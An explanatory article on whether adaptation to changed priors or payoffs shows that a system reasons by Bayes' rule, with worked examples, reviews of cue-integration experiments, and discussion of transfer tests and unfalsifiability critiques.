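# Does adapting to changed priors or payoffs show that a system reasons by Bayes' rule?

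## What is the difference between computing by Bayes' rule and acting as if one did?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities given new evidence. Thomas Bayes described it in an essay of 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked it into a system. It began as an account of how people ought to reason, and in the 1950s psychologists started to ask whether it also describes how they do reason. Bayesian models now cover perception, movement, navigation, language learning and many other abilities in humans and some other animals.

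A Bayesian model can predict a system's behaviour very well without showing how the system produces it. The system may apply Bayes' rule, have memorised good answers, or follow a rule of thumb that happens to agree with Bayes' rule. To tell these cases apart, researchers often change the problem, for instance by altering the rewards, and check whether the behaviour changes correctly straight away. Judging such experiments requires the rule itself, a couple of problems small enough to solve by hand, and some idea of what else could produce the same answers.

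### Bayes' rule and payoffs

The prior is the set of probabilities that a system gives to the possible states of the world before it sees the current evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is under each of those states. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence:

posterior probability of a state = (prior probability of the state × likelihood of the evidence under that state) ÷ overall probability of the evidence

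The overall probability of the evidence is the average of its likelihood under each state, weighted by that state's prior probability. Statisticians call this averaging marginalisation.

The entry on Bayesian decision theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through a medical example. A disease affects 2.5% of the population, and a blood test misses 5% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. Among 40,000 people, 1,000 have the disease, of whom 950 test positive, and 39,000 do not, of whom 1,950 test positive. So 950 of the 2,900 people who test positive have the disease, and the probability of disease given a positive result is about 33%. A person who tests positive is still probably healthy, even though the test is fairly accurate, because the disease is rare.

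The arithmetic is quicker with odds. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 39. The likelihood ratio is 19, because a positive result is 19 times as probable in the ill as in the healthy (95% against 5%). Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 19 to 39, or about 33% again.

To choose an action, a system needs payoffs as well as probabilities. Payoffs are the rewards and penalties for each action in each state of the world (economists call this a utility function, and some vision scientists call it a gain function). The standard rule is to multiply an action's payoff in each state by the posterior probability of that state, add the products to get the action's expected payoff, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

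Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, use the example of a pedestrian who sees a car coming. Suppose that crossing safely is worth 1, a collision is worth −1,000, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability of a collision, crossing has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000, which is above zero only when p is below about 1 in 1,000. If the errand becomes urgent and a safe crossing is worth 10, the limit rises to about 1 in 100, but the pedestrian's estimate of p need not change. Lippl and colleagues regard this separation of knowledge from action as central to probabilistic decision-making, and the separation is why changing the payoffs makes an interesting test.

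### Problem (a): locating a hidden target

A target is hidden somewhere along a line. Over many trials its positions have followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred at 0, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 2 cm. This distribution is the prior. On each trial the observer gets a cue, a noisy reading of the position whose errors also follow a bell curve. A cue is reliable when its variance, the square of its SD, is low.

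Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives another bell curve, with its peak somewhere between the prior mean and the cue. The peak lies where two pulls balance: the distance to the cue divided by the cue variance, and the distance to the prior mean divided by the prior variance. Solving for that point gives

estimate = w × cue + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + cue variance)

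The cue weight, w, is the share of the estimate that comes from the cue. *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the formula in this form. The peak of the posterior is its most probable value, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With bell curves, it equals the posterior mean, which is the best estimate when the penalty grows with the square of the error.

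With a prior SD of 2 and a cue SD of 2, w is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. A cue at 5 cm leads to an estimate of 2.5 cm. If the cue SD rises to 4, w falls to 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the same cue leads to an estimate of 1 cm.

A narrower prior has the same effect on the estimate. With a prior SD of 1 cm and a cue SD of 2 cm, the weight is 1/(1 + 4), again 0.2, because only the ratio of the two variances matters. But the remaining uncertainty differs. The posterior variance equals this weight times the cue variance, so the posterior SD is about 1.8 cm for the noisy cue with the wide prior and about 0.9 cm for the better cue with the narrow prior. An experimenter who records only where people point will not see this difference.

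A bias towards the prior mean does show up in pointing. For a target at 4 cm, the average estimate is 2 cm when w is 0.5 and 0.8 cm when w is 0.2. Psychologists call this bias the central tendency effect.

### Problem (b): choosing between two states

Here the world is in state A or B, and the observer gets a reading x and chooses between the two states. Readings average +1 in A and −1 in B, with Gaussian noise of SD s in both. A correct choice earns the payoff for that state, and a wrong choice earns nothing. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, introduce the theory with a problem of the same type, in which a signal is either present or absent.

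The expected payoff of choosing A is the posterior probability of A times the payoff for A, and likewise for B. Comparing the two leads to a simple rule. Choose A when

likelihood ratio of A to B > (prior of B × payoff for B) ÷ (prior of A × payoff for A)

For two bell curves centred on +1 and −1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out at 2x/s². The rule therefore comes down to a cut-off on the reading itself:

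choose A when x > (s²/2) × ln[(prior of B × payoff for B) ÷ (prior of A × payoff for A)]

With equal priors and equal payoffs, the logarithm is zero and so is the cut-off. Doubling the payoff for A changes the logarithm to ln(1/2), about −0.69, which moves the cut-off to −0.35 when s = 1 and to −1.39 when s = 2. The same bonus should shift the cut-off four times as far when the noise doubles, because a noisier reading is weaker evidence and the payoff should count for more against it. At either cut-off, the probability of A is one third, so choosing A (a one-third chance of 2) and choosing B (a two-thirds chance of 1) have the same expected payoff.

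Making A twice as probable as B, with equal payoffs, moves the cut-off by the same amount as doubling the payoff for A. The rule multiplies the prior by the payoff, so choices alone cannot show which of them an observer has adjusted. The posterior probability of A at the cut-off does differ, and is now one half. An observer who also had to report a probability would therefore give a different figure in the two cases while making identical choices.

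### Where the dispute lies

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. The first level covers what the system has to work out, and why. The second covers the algorithm, meaning the steps and internal representations the system uses. The third covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) retells Marr's example of an adding machine. At the first level, the machine adds numbers. The second level covers whether it represents them as Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and the third covers whether it is built from gears or transistors.

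Many Bayesian modellers say that they work only at the first level. Bechtel and Shagrir quote three leading modellers, Chater, Tenenbaum and Yuille, as saying there is "no commitment concerning how the cognitive system actually attempts to solve" the problem. Similarly, according to the entry on Bayesian models of cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, if a model fits people's behaviour, any mechanism psychologists later propose has to produce behaviour consistent with it. Maloney and Zhang draw a similar distinction for experimenters, who can use the Bayesian observer as a benchmark for how close a person comes to the best possible score, or propose it as a model of the process itself. A person's good score against the benchmark does not show that they use that process.

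Whether a system computes by Bayes' rule is therefore a question about the second level, the level of algorithms. People easily confuse the levels. Most models in cognitive science are claims about algorithms, so readers tend to assume that a well-fitting Bayesian model is one too.

The third level matters less here than one might expect, because nobody in this debate supposes that a brain must contain written numbers such as 0.6. *The Bayesian brain* describes a model neuron for a problem like (b), which starts at a resting voltage and adds a fixed amount for each incoming spike. If the resting voltage matches the logarithm of the prior odds (with a correction for overall firing rates), and each spike adds the logarithm of the ratio between the firing rates in the two states, then the voltage at any moment equals the logarithm of the posterior odds, and the cell would be computing Bayes'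 rule by addition. Real neurons may not work like this, since the scheme needs precise knowledge of the incoming firing rates, a problem that the chapter points out.

### Four ways to the same answers

Suppose four systems have practised problem (a) for a long time, always with a prior SD of 2 cm and a cue that was either sharp (SD 2 cm) or blurred (SD 4 cm). Given a reading of 5 cm, all four now answer 2.5 cm for a sharp cue and 1 cm for a blurred one.

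One system explicitly calculates with Bayes' rule. It stores a mean and a variance for the prior, takes in the variance of the cue, and combines the two distributions on every trial.

Another is a look-up table learner. It has stored the response 2.5 for "5 cm, sharp" and the response 1 for "5 cm, blurred" because those responses did well in practice. It has similar entries for the other readings and represents no probabilities.

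A heuristic is a rule that yields good responses without combining a prior and a likelihood by Bayes' rule, though it may still use a measure of uncertainty. In an example from Lippl and colleagues, a system has a positive number a that grows as the cue looks less reliable, and it answers with a/(1 + a) × usual position + 1/(1 + a) × cue. It therefore follows the common-sense idea of relying more on the usual position when the cue is poor. If a is 1 for sharp cues and 4 for blurred ones, the cue weights are 0.5 and 0.2, exactly the Bayesian values. They match because the formula for w becomes this rule when a is the cue variance divided by the prior variance, but a system could arrive at the rule without representing a distribution.

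The last system uses amortised inference, a learned mapping from inputs straight to approximate posteriors or actions. For example, a neural network might train on many thousands of trials, each with a reading, a type of cue and the true position, and adjust its connections to reduce its squared error. The posterior mean is the function with the smallest average squared error, so the network's answers move towards 2.5 and 1 although nobody has given it a prior. Most of the computation happens during training, and a new trial needs only one quick pass through the network. Unlike the table, the network can also give sensible answers for readings between those it was trained on.

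### What counts as genuine

Researchers use two standards, one strict and one broad, for calling such a system genuinely Bayesian, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

*The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the strict sense. Its hypothesis is that the algorithms of cognition explicitly use Bayes' rule. An observer can meet this definition while holding mistaken beliefs about the world or about rewards. For example, an observer who believes that the prior SD is 1 when it is really 2 will give a sharp cue a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and will do worse for it, but the calculation is still Bayesian.

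The definition excludes some models that their designers built as Bayesian. A sampling algorithm for problem (a) might draw candidate positions at random from the prior, keep each with a probability proportional to its likelihood, and average those it keeps. A predictive-coding algorithm might start from the prior mean and adjust its guess gradually until the errors relative to the cue and to the prior balance. Both would end up close to 2.5. Xue and Rahnev say that some sampling, predictive-coding and amortised models are not explicit-Bayes, though they are still Bayesian as descriptions of the problem. They treat simple heuristics, such as using only the most informative factor, in the same way. Other researchers have shown that such heuristics can be described as Bayesian inference with extreme priors, but the steps themselves don't use Bayes' rule.

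They are this strict because almost any model of cognition takes account of uncertainty in some way, or is rational in some sense. Looser criteria would therefore not distinguish Bayesian models from others, and a claim that met only those criteria could hardly turn out false.

The difference can also be hard to test. In problem (b), one system might calculate the probability of A on every trial, while another only compares the reading with a stored cut-off of −0.35. Xue and Rahnev count only the first as explicit-Bayes, yet the two make the same choice every time as long as s, the priors and the payoffs stay fixed. They accept that the hypothesis is then neither supported nor rejected until someone collects data that separate the models, and they suggest varying priors, rewards and stimulus strength together. The boundary may also be less sharp than the definition suggests. Bayes' rule becomes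 addition when written in logarithms, so a system that scales its reading and adds an offset is already doing the right arithmetic. Whether it is applying Bayes' rule then depends on whether the offset represents a prior or is just a habit.

In the broad sense, a process is Bayesian if it plays the role of probabilistic inference, whatever its steps. Its computations need only approximate the ones that probability theory would prescribe, given some set of assumptions about priors and likelihoods. Sampling, predictive coding and amortised inference can all meet this standard. Lippl and colleagues prefer it to a looser and a stricter one. The looser standard counts any internal signal as probabilistic because an ideal observer could treat it as evidence, so everything qualifies. The stricter one requires the system to represent the mathematics of probability itself, which would include people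 consciously doing statistics but probably exclude most other human and animal behaviour. They think that most experimental work relies on the broad sense, though rarely explicitly.

How good the approximation has to be is also disputed. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* argues that because Bayesian models appeal to approximations, they cannot show that people are rational by Bayes' standard. The paper also rejects the reply that being approximately rational in this sense is enough. Its subject is rationality, not mechanism, so a defender of the broad sense could accept the argument and still hold that the approximating process is a kind of probabilistic inference.

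The uncertainty heuristic is a bigger problem for the broad sense. It gives the same answers as a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, so it seems to qualify by the standard of role, even though someone could invent it without having heard of probability. The look-up table raises the same problem in a cruder form, since its response on every practised trial is the posterior mean. Anyone who wants the broad sense to exclude the table has to specify which problems, beyond the practised ones, a system must solve in agreement with Bayes' rule.

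## Why does near-optimal performance on one task not settle the question?

Two experiments from the early 2000s, one on judging size by sight and touch and the other on reaching for a target, did much to make the Bayesian account attractive. In both, people's responses were close to optimal under Bayes' rule.

### Sight and touch

In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a raised bar about 55 mm tall. Participants saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb, through devices that pushed back as a real object would. The experimenters could therefore make the bar's visible height differ from the height participants felt. They could also make vision less reliable by scattering the dots.

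In one set of trials, participants used a single sense to pick the taller of two bars. Ernst and Banks measured the threshold, the difference in height at which people chose the taller bar 84% of the time. For touch it was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For sight it ranged from 4% with clean dots to 20% with the most scattered ones. Variance is proportional to the square of the threshold, so these figures predict how people should combine the senses:

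weight of sight = (touch threshold)² ÷ [(sight threshold)² + (touch threshold)²]

This is the cue weight from problem (a), with touch replacing the prior. Using the rounded thresholds, the weight is about 0.82 for clean dots and 0.15 for the most scattered dots.

In the combined trials, participants compared a bar whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm with a bar whose two heights matched. Suppose someone sees 58 mm, feels 52 mm, and judges the bar to be as tall as a matched bar of 57 mm. Sight then has a weight of 5/6. Ernst and Banks measured weights close to the predicted ones. The thresholds for the two senses together were also close to the predictions, which were lower than the thresholds for either sense alone.

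The single-sense trials had fixed the model's predictions, so the model could not be adjusted to fit the combined data. Participants got no feedback, and the amount of scatter varied at random from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights within the one second that each bar was present. But four people is a small sample, and Maloney and Zhang warn that an experiment may miss a departure from the optimum simply because it is too weak to detect one. The model also uses a flat prior, with every height equally probable, so the experiment did not test whether people use priors.

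### Reaching with a shifted cursor

Körding and Wolpert (2004), in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, gave people a prior to learn. Ten participants reached for a target without seeing their hand, using a cursor that represented the fingertip. On each trial the computer shifted the cursor sideways by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm to the right and an SD of 0.5 cm. The cursor vanished at the start of the reach. Halfway through, it either stayed hidden or reappeared for a tenth of a second, as one clear dot or as a cloud of 25 dots with an SD of 1 or 2 cm. Each participant made 2,000 reaches, and Körding and Wolpert analysed the last 1,000.

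When the cursor did not come back, participants aimed 0.97 cm to the left on average, almost exactly cancelling the mean shift. When the cursor did come back, they relied on it less the blurrier it was. Körding and Wolpert inferred from the errors that participants treated the clear dot, the small cloud and the large cloud as readings with SDs of 0.36, 0.67 and 0.8 cm. These SDs correspond to cue weights of about 0.66, 0.36 and 0.28 by the formula for problem (a).

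A rival explanation is that participants simply learn which correction to make for each halfway position, without using a prior or a measure of uncertainty. To rule this out, Körding and Wolpert showed the cursor's final position only on trials with the clear dot. Anyone who had learned a mapping from those trials alone would give the clouds the same weight as the dot, but participants did not.

Their second experiment lacked this control. Six other people faced a prior with two peaks 4 cm apart, and the participants' corrections followed a bent curve, as Bayes' rule predicts for such a prior. But the participants saw the final position on every trial, so they could have learned the curve directly.

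Körding and Wolpert also had no separate measure of how well people could see the shift, and they describe the match with Bayes' rule as qualitative. To calculate the three SDs, they assumed that participants had learned the true prior SD of 0.5 cm. If participants believed it was 1 cm, the same reaches would imply SDs twice as large. The method for recovering each person's prior uses these SDs as inputs, so it can check the prior's centre and shape but provides little evidence about its width.

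Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, reanalyzed the individual trials and dispute that people learned the distribution at all. On trials without a glimpse of the cursor, a 1 cm difference in the last shift a participant had seen changed the aim by about 0.29 cm. The average of all the earlier shifts had no significant effect, and they conclude that people had a recency bias. Their conclusion seems too strong, because that average hardly moves after a thousand trials, so its effect would be very hard to detect. Also, if people only copied the last shift, a 1 cm difference in it would change their aim by about 1 cm rather than the observed 0.29 cm.

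Duffy and colleagues also report that people responded more strongly to the clouds than to the clear dot. On their main measure, however, a participant who corrected fully for the glimpse would score zero, so higher scores for the clouds seem to mean weaker correction, as in the original analysis. They say that other measures support their reading.

### A learner that needs no distributions

Körding and Wolpert conclude that people "internally represent" both the distribution of shifts and their own visual uncertainty. Ma, Beck and colleagues go further in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (2006), taking near-optimal performance to imply that neurons represent probability distributions and combine them by something close to Bayes' rule.

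Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is necessary for the claim that a system reasons by Bayes' rule but is weak evidence for it. A process that bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can learn from reward alone to combine cues almost optimally.

The look-up table for problem (a) could come about in this way. For each situation, such as "reading near 5 cm, sharp cue", the learner keeps a running average of the reward that each possible response has earned. Suppose that the penalty for a miss is the square of the distance. Each practice trial then goes as follows:

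1. The learner identifies the situation.
2. It usually gives the response with the best average so far, but now and then it tries another.
3. It receives the reward, for example −4 for a miss of 2 cm.
4. It moves the stored average for that response a small way towards the reward it has just received.

No step uses a prior or a likelihood. But over many trials with a sharp reading of 5 cm, the target's true positions have the posterior mean of 2.5 cm and the posterior variance of 2. The average reward for a response r therefore settles near −[(r − 2.5)² + 2]. This is −8.25 for an answer of 5, −2.25 for an answer of 2, and −2, the maximum, for an answer of 2.5. For blurred cues, the same process leads to an answer of 1 cm. An experimenter would measure cue weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and might well conclude that the learner knew the prior.

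The learner learns a number that tracks its uncertainty, because the average reward for the best response is the negative of the posterior variance. But it uses that number only to compare responses within one situation.

In *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to how people might learn to combine cues as they grow up. They found that a model-free reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from reward without a model of its surroundings, could learn the task.

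Such a learner needs feedback, but Ernst and Banks gave none, and Körding and Wolpert gave none for the clouds of dots. The learner would have to rely on habits formed over years of handling objects in good and bad light, and treat an artificial cloud of dots as another blurry view. The experiments do not rule this out, but it would require more than a table of practised cases.

Ernst and Banks doubted that the brain has to calculate variances. They imagine two populations of neurons, one for sight and one for touch, in which each cell responds most to a particular height. A clear view produces a narrow peak of activity across the visual cells, and a noisy view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the two patterns point by point, the result peaks nearer to the narrower one, and the brain doesn't have to calculate the weights separately. This could still be Bayesian in the broad sense,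 since Bayes' rule combines two likelihoods by multiplying them when the prior is flat.

### Trading the prior against the payoffs

In problem (b), the prior and the payoffs affect choices only through their product, so even an experimenter who knew that a person was using Bayes' rule could not separate the two from one set of choices.

Suppose that the noise SD is 1 and that a person chooses A whenever the reading is above −0.35. All of these observers would do the same:

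| Believed probability of A | Payoff for A | Payoff for B | Believed noise SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.543 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third observer expects A four times out of five but cares twice as much about getting B right. The fourth is wrong about the noise, but a weaker belief in A offsets the error. More trials of the same kind would never tell them apart. Lippl and colleagues call the general problem model indeterminacy, meaning that almost any behaviour on one task fits Bayesian inference under some choice of prior, likelihood and payoffs.

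### Turning a penalty into a prior

A person can also look as if they have a prior when they only have a preference about responses. Suppose that someone doing problem (a) finds it tiring to move a hand far from the centre of the line, and picks the estimate that minimises

cost = (estimate − cue)² + k × (estimate − centre)²

where k is the importance of effort. The cost is lowest at (cue + k × centre)/(1 + k). This is the formula of the uncertainty heuristic with k in place of a, so it matches the Bayesian answers if k is 1 for sharp cues and 4 for blurred ones.

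To rewrite this as Bayesian inference, divide the cost by −2v, where v is any positive number, and take the exponential. The sum becomes a product:

exp[−(estimate − cue)² ÷ 2v] × exp[−(estimate − centre)² ÷ (2v/k)]

Up to scaling, the first factor is a Gaussian likelihood with variance v, and the second is a Gaussian prior with variance v/k. The lowest cost gives the highest product, so the person who avoids effort chooses the MAP estimate. Lippl and colleagues argue that in general one cannot distinguish MAP estimation from optimising an objective function. The rewriting works for almost any cost, as long as the exponentials have a finite total, so that they can be scaled into probabilities.

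Since v can be any positive number, the same responses fit a confident Bayesian with a narrow posterior and an unsure one with a wide posterior. The effort explanation needs a separate reason for k to rise from 1 to 4 when the cue gets blurry, whereas in the Bayesian explanation that change follows from the cue's variance. This makes the Bayesian explanation more attractive, but someone could add a rule that people save effort when they cannot see well.

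### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result about decision rules that ties good performance to Bayes' rule even more closely. Maloney (2000), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision*, explains the ideas behind it for vision scientists. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible reading. One rule dominates another if its expected payoff is at least as high in every state of the world and higher in at least one. A wise decision maker considers only admissible rules, which are those that no other rule dominates.

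In problem (b), with a noise SD of 1 and a payoff of 1 for each correct choice, tossing a coin is right half the time in either state. A cut-off at 0 is right 84% of the time in either state, so it dominates the coin. A cut-off at 1 is right 98% of the time in B but only 50% in A, so neither cut-off dominates the other.

We can plot each rule as a point, with its expected payoffs in A and B on the two axes. If people may also choose between rules at random, the possible points fill a region without dents, and the admissible rules lie along its upper-right edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states. If those weights are the prior, no rule in the region has a higher expected payoff than the one at that point, so the rule is Bayesian for that prior. For the cut-off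 at 1, the weights are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of B. A person who uses this cut-off out of habit therefore makes the same choices as a Bayesian who gives A a probability of 12%.

The theorem takes the likelihoods and payoffs as given and allows random mixing of rules. With a finite number of states, every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior, provided that expected payoffs have an upper limit and the region of achievable expected payoffs includes its own edge. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, mainly on the continuity of the payoffs and likelihoods, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. In problem (a), taking the cue at face value is such a limit when the target could be anywhere on an endless line. The weight on the cue approaches 1 as the prior gets wider, but no prior makes it exactly 1.

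The theorem weakens the case for inferring a Bayesian mechanism from good performance, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to be Bayesian. Any sufficiently good rule will have a Bayesian description, however the system arrived at it. The prior in that description is a set of weights that nobody has to believe. (Leonard Savage's theorem starts instead from a person's preferences over many choices.) If the likelihood is also open to choice, even the coin-tosser can be described as a Bayesian who thinks that A and B are equally probable and that the readings are uninformative.

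### The charge of unfalsifiability

If almost any behaviour can count as Bayesian, it is hard to see what could count against the Bayesian account. Lippl and colleagues cite critics, including Jones and Love (2011) and Bowers and Davis (2012), who argue that a theory seems unfalsifiable if the modeller can pick whatever prior suits the data. Maloney and Zhang, who use Bayesian models themselves, accept much of this criticism. They describe the Bayesian approach as a mathematical language rather than a specific falsifiable hypothesis, and they say that many of its applications to perception and action consist of fitting a model to data already collected.

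Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied in 2012 that Bayesian models belong at Marr's first level, which describes the problem a system solves, not the algorithm it uses. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, which is a language for writing models and so isn't itself true or false. Individual models can still fail. Ernst and Banks had measured the reliability of each sense separately, so they would have had to reject their model if participants had kept giving sight a weight of 0.8 when the dots were badly scattered.

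But if a Bayesian model describes only the problem, its success is not evidence that the brain stores priors or multiplies them by likelihoods. The reward-trained learner fits such a model just as well as a system that calculates with Bayes' rule. Anyone who defends Bayesian models in this way needs other evidence to claim, as Körding and Wolpert do, that people represent distributions. Pouget, with Ma and colleagues, also inferred from near-optimal behaviour that neurons represent distributions. That claim has to rest instead on their further argument, which is based on the variability of neural responses.

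### Bayesian reasoning from false assumptions

Requiring the correct prior as well as the correct calculation would make the Bayesian account testable again, because anyone who fell clearly short of the optimum would not count as Bayesian. Lippl and colleagues reject this requirement because statisticians often work with models that are wrong about the world, and nobody denies that their calculations are probabilistic.

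Maloney and Zhang argue that even for a simple task such as judging shape from shading, the world has too many possible states for anyone to learn an exact prior from experience. They therefore expect to find "imperfectly optimal" observers, who follow Bayesian decision theory but with mistaken priors, likelihoods or payoffs.

The mistakes may reduce accuracy a lot or very little. In problem (b), with a noise SD of 1 and equal payoffs, suppose that A is the true state 80% of the time. An observer who knows this makes the right choice on 88.8% of trials. One who thinks the figure is 60% is right on 86.6%, and a small experiment could easily miss the difference. Using a cut-off of 0, which ignores the prior, gives 84.1%. An observer who thinks A is true only 20% of the time is right on 68.7% of trials, which is much worse than ignoring the prior, even though the observer makes no error in the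 calculation.

Maloney and Mamassian's requirement of near-ideal performance is therefore too strict for observers of this kind. Maloney and Zhang suggest checking instead whether a person uses the same prior in different tasks, even if that prior is wrong.

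## What is a transfer test, and why is passing one evidence?

A transfer test changes part of a task that a system has already practised and checks whether it responds correctly straight away, before it can relearn. Maloney and Mamassian proposed such tests in 2009 because good performance on one task is weak evidence that a system reasons by Bayes' rule. Under their criteria, an organism that reasons this way should adapt quickly, "without learning", to a new task in a familiar environment and to a familiar task in a new environment.

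Maloney and Mamassian thought it unclear whether claims that perception is Bayesian inference were meaningful. They offered the criteria as the beginning of an operational definition, which gives a claim meaning by specifying how to test it.

In a transfer test, a person must combine something learned in one task with something new. Maloney and Zhang use the term "comparison test" for their own check of whether a person uses the same prior in different tasks.

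### Separate parts

A Bayesian system stores the prior, the likelihood and the payoffs separately and works out the decision rule from them. If the payoffs change, it can calculate a new rule from the new payoffs and the same prior and likelihood. A look-up table learner stores only the decision rule. It has no record of how much the prior and the payoffs each contributed to a response, so it cannot correct for a change in either without more practice.

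The four Bayesian observers in problem (b) all use a cut-off of −0.35. Suppose the experimenter announces new payoffs, 1 for a correct choice of A and 4 for a correct choice of B, and the observers fully adopt them.

| Believed probability of A | Old payoffs for A and B | Believed noise SD | Old cut-off | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
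| 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 1 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.543 | 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.35 | 2.43 |

All four observers would respond differently to this single change of payoffs. A look-up table learner would keep its cut-off at −0.35 until the new rewards gradually moved it.

Separate parts also save memory when circumstances vary. With three priors, three cue reliabilities and three payoff schemes, there are 27 combinations. A table needs an entry for each combination, and each entry must list a response to every possible reading. A Bayesian system needs only nine parts. A fourth payoff scheme would add nine entries to the table but only one part to the Bayesian system. The Bayesian system could practise all nine parts in just three combinations, provided that no two shared a prior, reliability or payoff scheme, which would leave the other 24 combinations as tests.

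Separate parts need less storage than a table only if circumstances change, since a single combination takes one table entry but three parts. Separate parts also require more calculation at the moment of choice. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, mention the common objection that exact Bayesian computation takes so much attention and working memory that the brain might use heuristics in complex tasks instead. The smaller storage requirement is a reason a brain might store the parts separately, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

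### What an experimenter can change

Payoffs are the easiest thing to change, because the experimenter can tell people the new ones. The prior and the likelihood stay the same. Maloney and Zhang count several such experiments, with people and with mice, as successful transfer.

A new prior is harder to introduce because people usually learn a prior from feedback about where the targets were, and the same feedback could train a look-up table. The experimenter can avoid this problem by displaying the new prior on the screen, or by letting people learn it with one type of cue and testing them with another.

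People may be able to see a new likelihood in the cue itself. Kiryakova and colleagues asked people to find a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots, and later introduced a more scattered cloud than any used in training. Every cloud of a given type had exactly the same spread, so people could in principle judge its reliability at a glance. But people may still misjudge an unfamiliar cue. Sato and Kording (2014), in *How much to trust the senses*, point out that most studies assume people know the likelihood, although the quality of the senses changes and people have to learn about that too.

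It also matters whether the new reliability lies within the practised range. Suppose a system has trained on problem (a) with a prior SD of 2 cm and cue SDs of 2 and 4 cm, so its cue weights are 0.5 and 0.2. For a cue SD of 3 cm, the Bayesian weight is 0.31, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.35 that a system would use if it drew a straight line between the two practised weights. For a cue SD of 8 cm, the Bayesian weight is 0.06, but the straight line gives −0.4, so the system would point to the wrong side of the centre. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, call the two cases interpolation and extrapolation, and tested both.

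Finally, an experimenter can combine a prior and a cue that the system has encountered separately but never together. This removes the worry that the system hasn't yet learned one of them.

### A withheld pair

Suppose targets in problem (a) come in two colours. The prior for blue targets has an SD of 2 cm and the prior for green targets has an SD of 6 cm. Both are centred at 0. During training, blue targets appear with sharp cues (SD 2 cm) and blurred cues (SD 4 cm), but green targets appear only with sharp cues. A well-trained system has cue weights of 0.5 for blue targets with sharp cues, 0.2 for blue targets with blurred cues, and 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9 for green targets with sharp cues.

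The test is a green target with a blurred cue. A Bayesian system has learned the prior for green targets and the reliability of blurred cues, so it uses a weight of 36/(36 + 16) = 0.69. A pure look-up table has no entry for this pair. In practice, the learner would have to do something, perhaps by borrowing from the entries it does have:

| How the system treats the withheld pair | Cue weight | Answer to a reading of 5 cm |
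|---|---|---|
| Combines the learned prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule | 0.69 | 3.5 cm |
| Reuses the weight for blue targets with blurred cues | 0.2 | 1 cm |
| Reuses the weight for green targets with sharp cues | 0.9 | 4.5 cm |
| Averages those two weights | 0.55 | 2.75 cm |
| Lowers the green weight by 0.3, as blurring did for blue | 0.6 | 3 cm |

Sato and Kording used a similar design with people. As Kiryakova and colleagues describe it, participants first practised one prior with both kinds of cue for 400 trials. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials participants saw only one kind of cue. In the test, the other kind of cue came back, now paired with the new prior, and participants no longer got feedback.

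The prediction of 0.69 assumes that people have learned the true variances, but a similar prediction can be made even if they haven't. The formula for the cue weight implies that w/(1 − w) equals the prior variance divided by the cue variance. In training, this ratio is 1 for blue targets with sharp cues, 0.25 for blue targets with blurred cues, and 9 for green targets with sharp cues. Blurring the cue divides the ratio by four for blue targets, so it should do the same for green ones, giving a ratio of 2.25, or a weight of 0.69.

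An experimenter can therefore predict the withheld weight from the three training weights, without knowing what variances the person believes in. Someone who thinks both cues have half their real variance will have training weights of about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.95, which give a Bayesian prediction of 0.82 for the withheld pair. If the experimenter instead used 0.69, the prediction from the real variances, this person would seem to fail despite combining the parts perfectly.

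The test has a weakness, because a system that had only learned to divide the ratio by four whenever the cue looked blurred would also pass.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass supports the Bayesian account only to the extent that its rivals would have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a Bayesian system passes a certain test with probability 0.8 and a look-up table passes with probability 0.05. The Bayesian system could fail because it is inattentive or misjudges the cue, and the table could pass because a guess happens to land close to the right answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so by Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds between the two should be 94% confident after a pass that the system is Bayesian.

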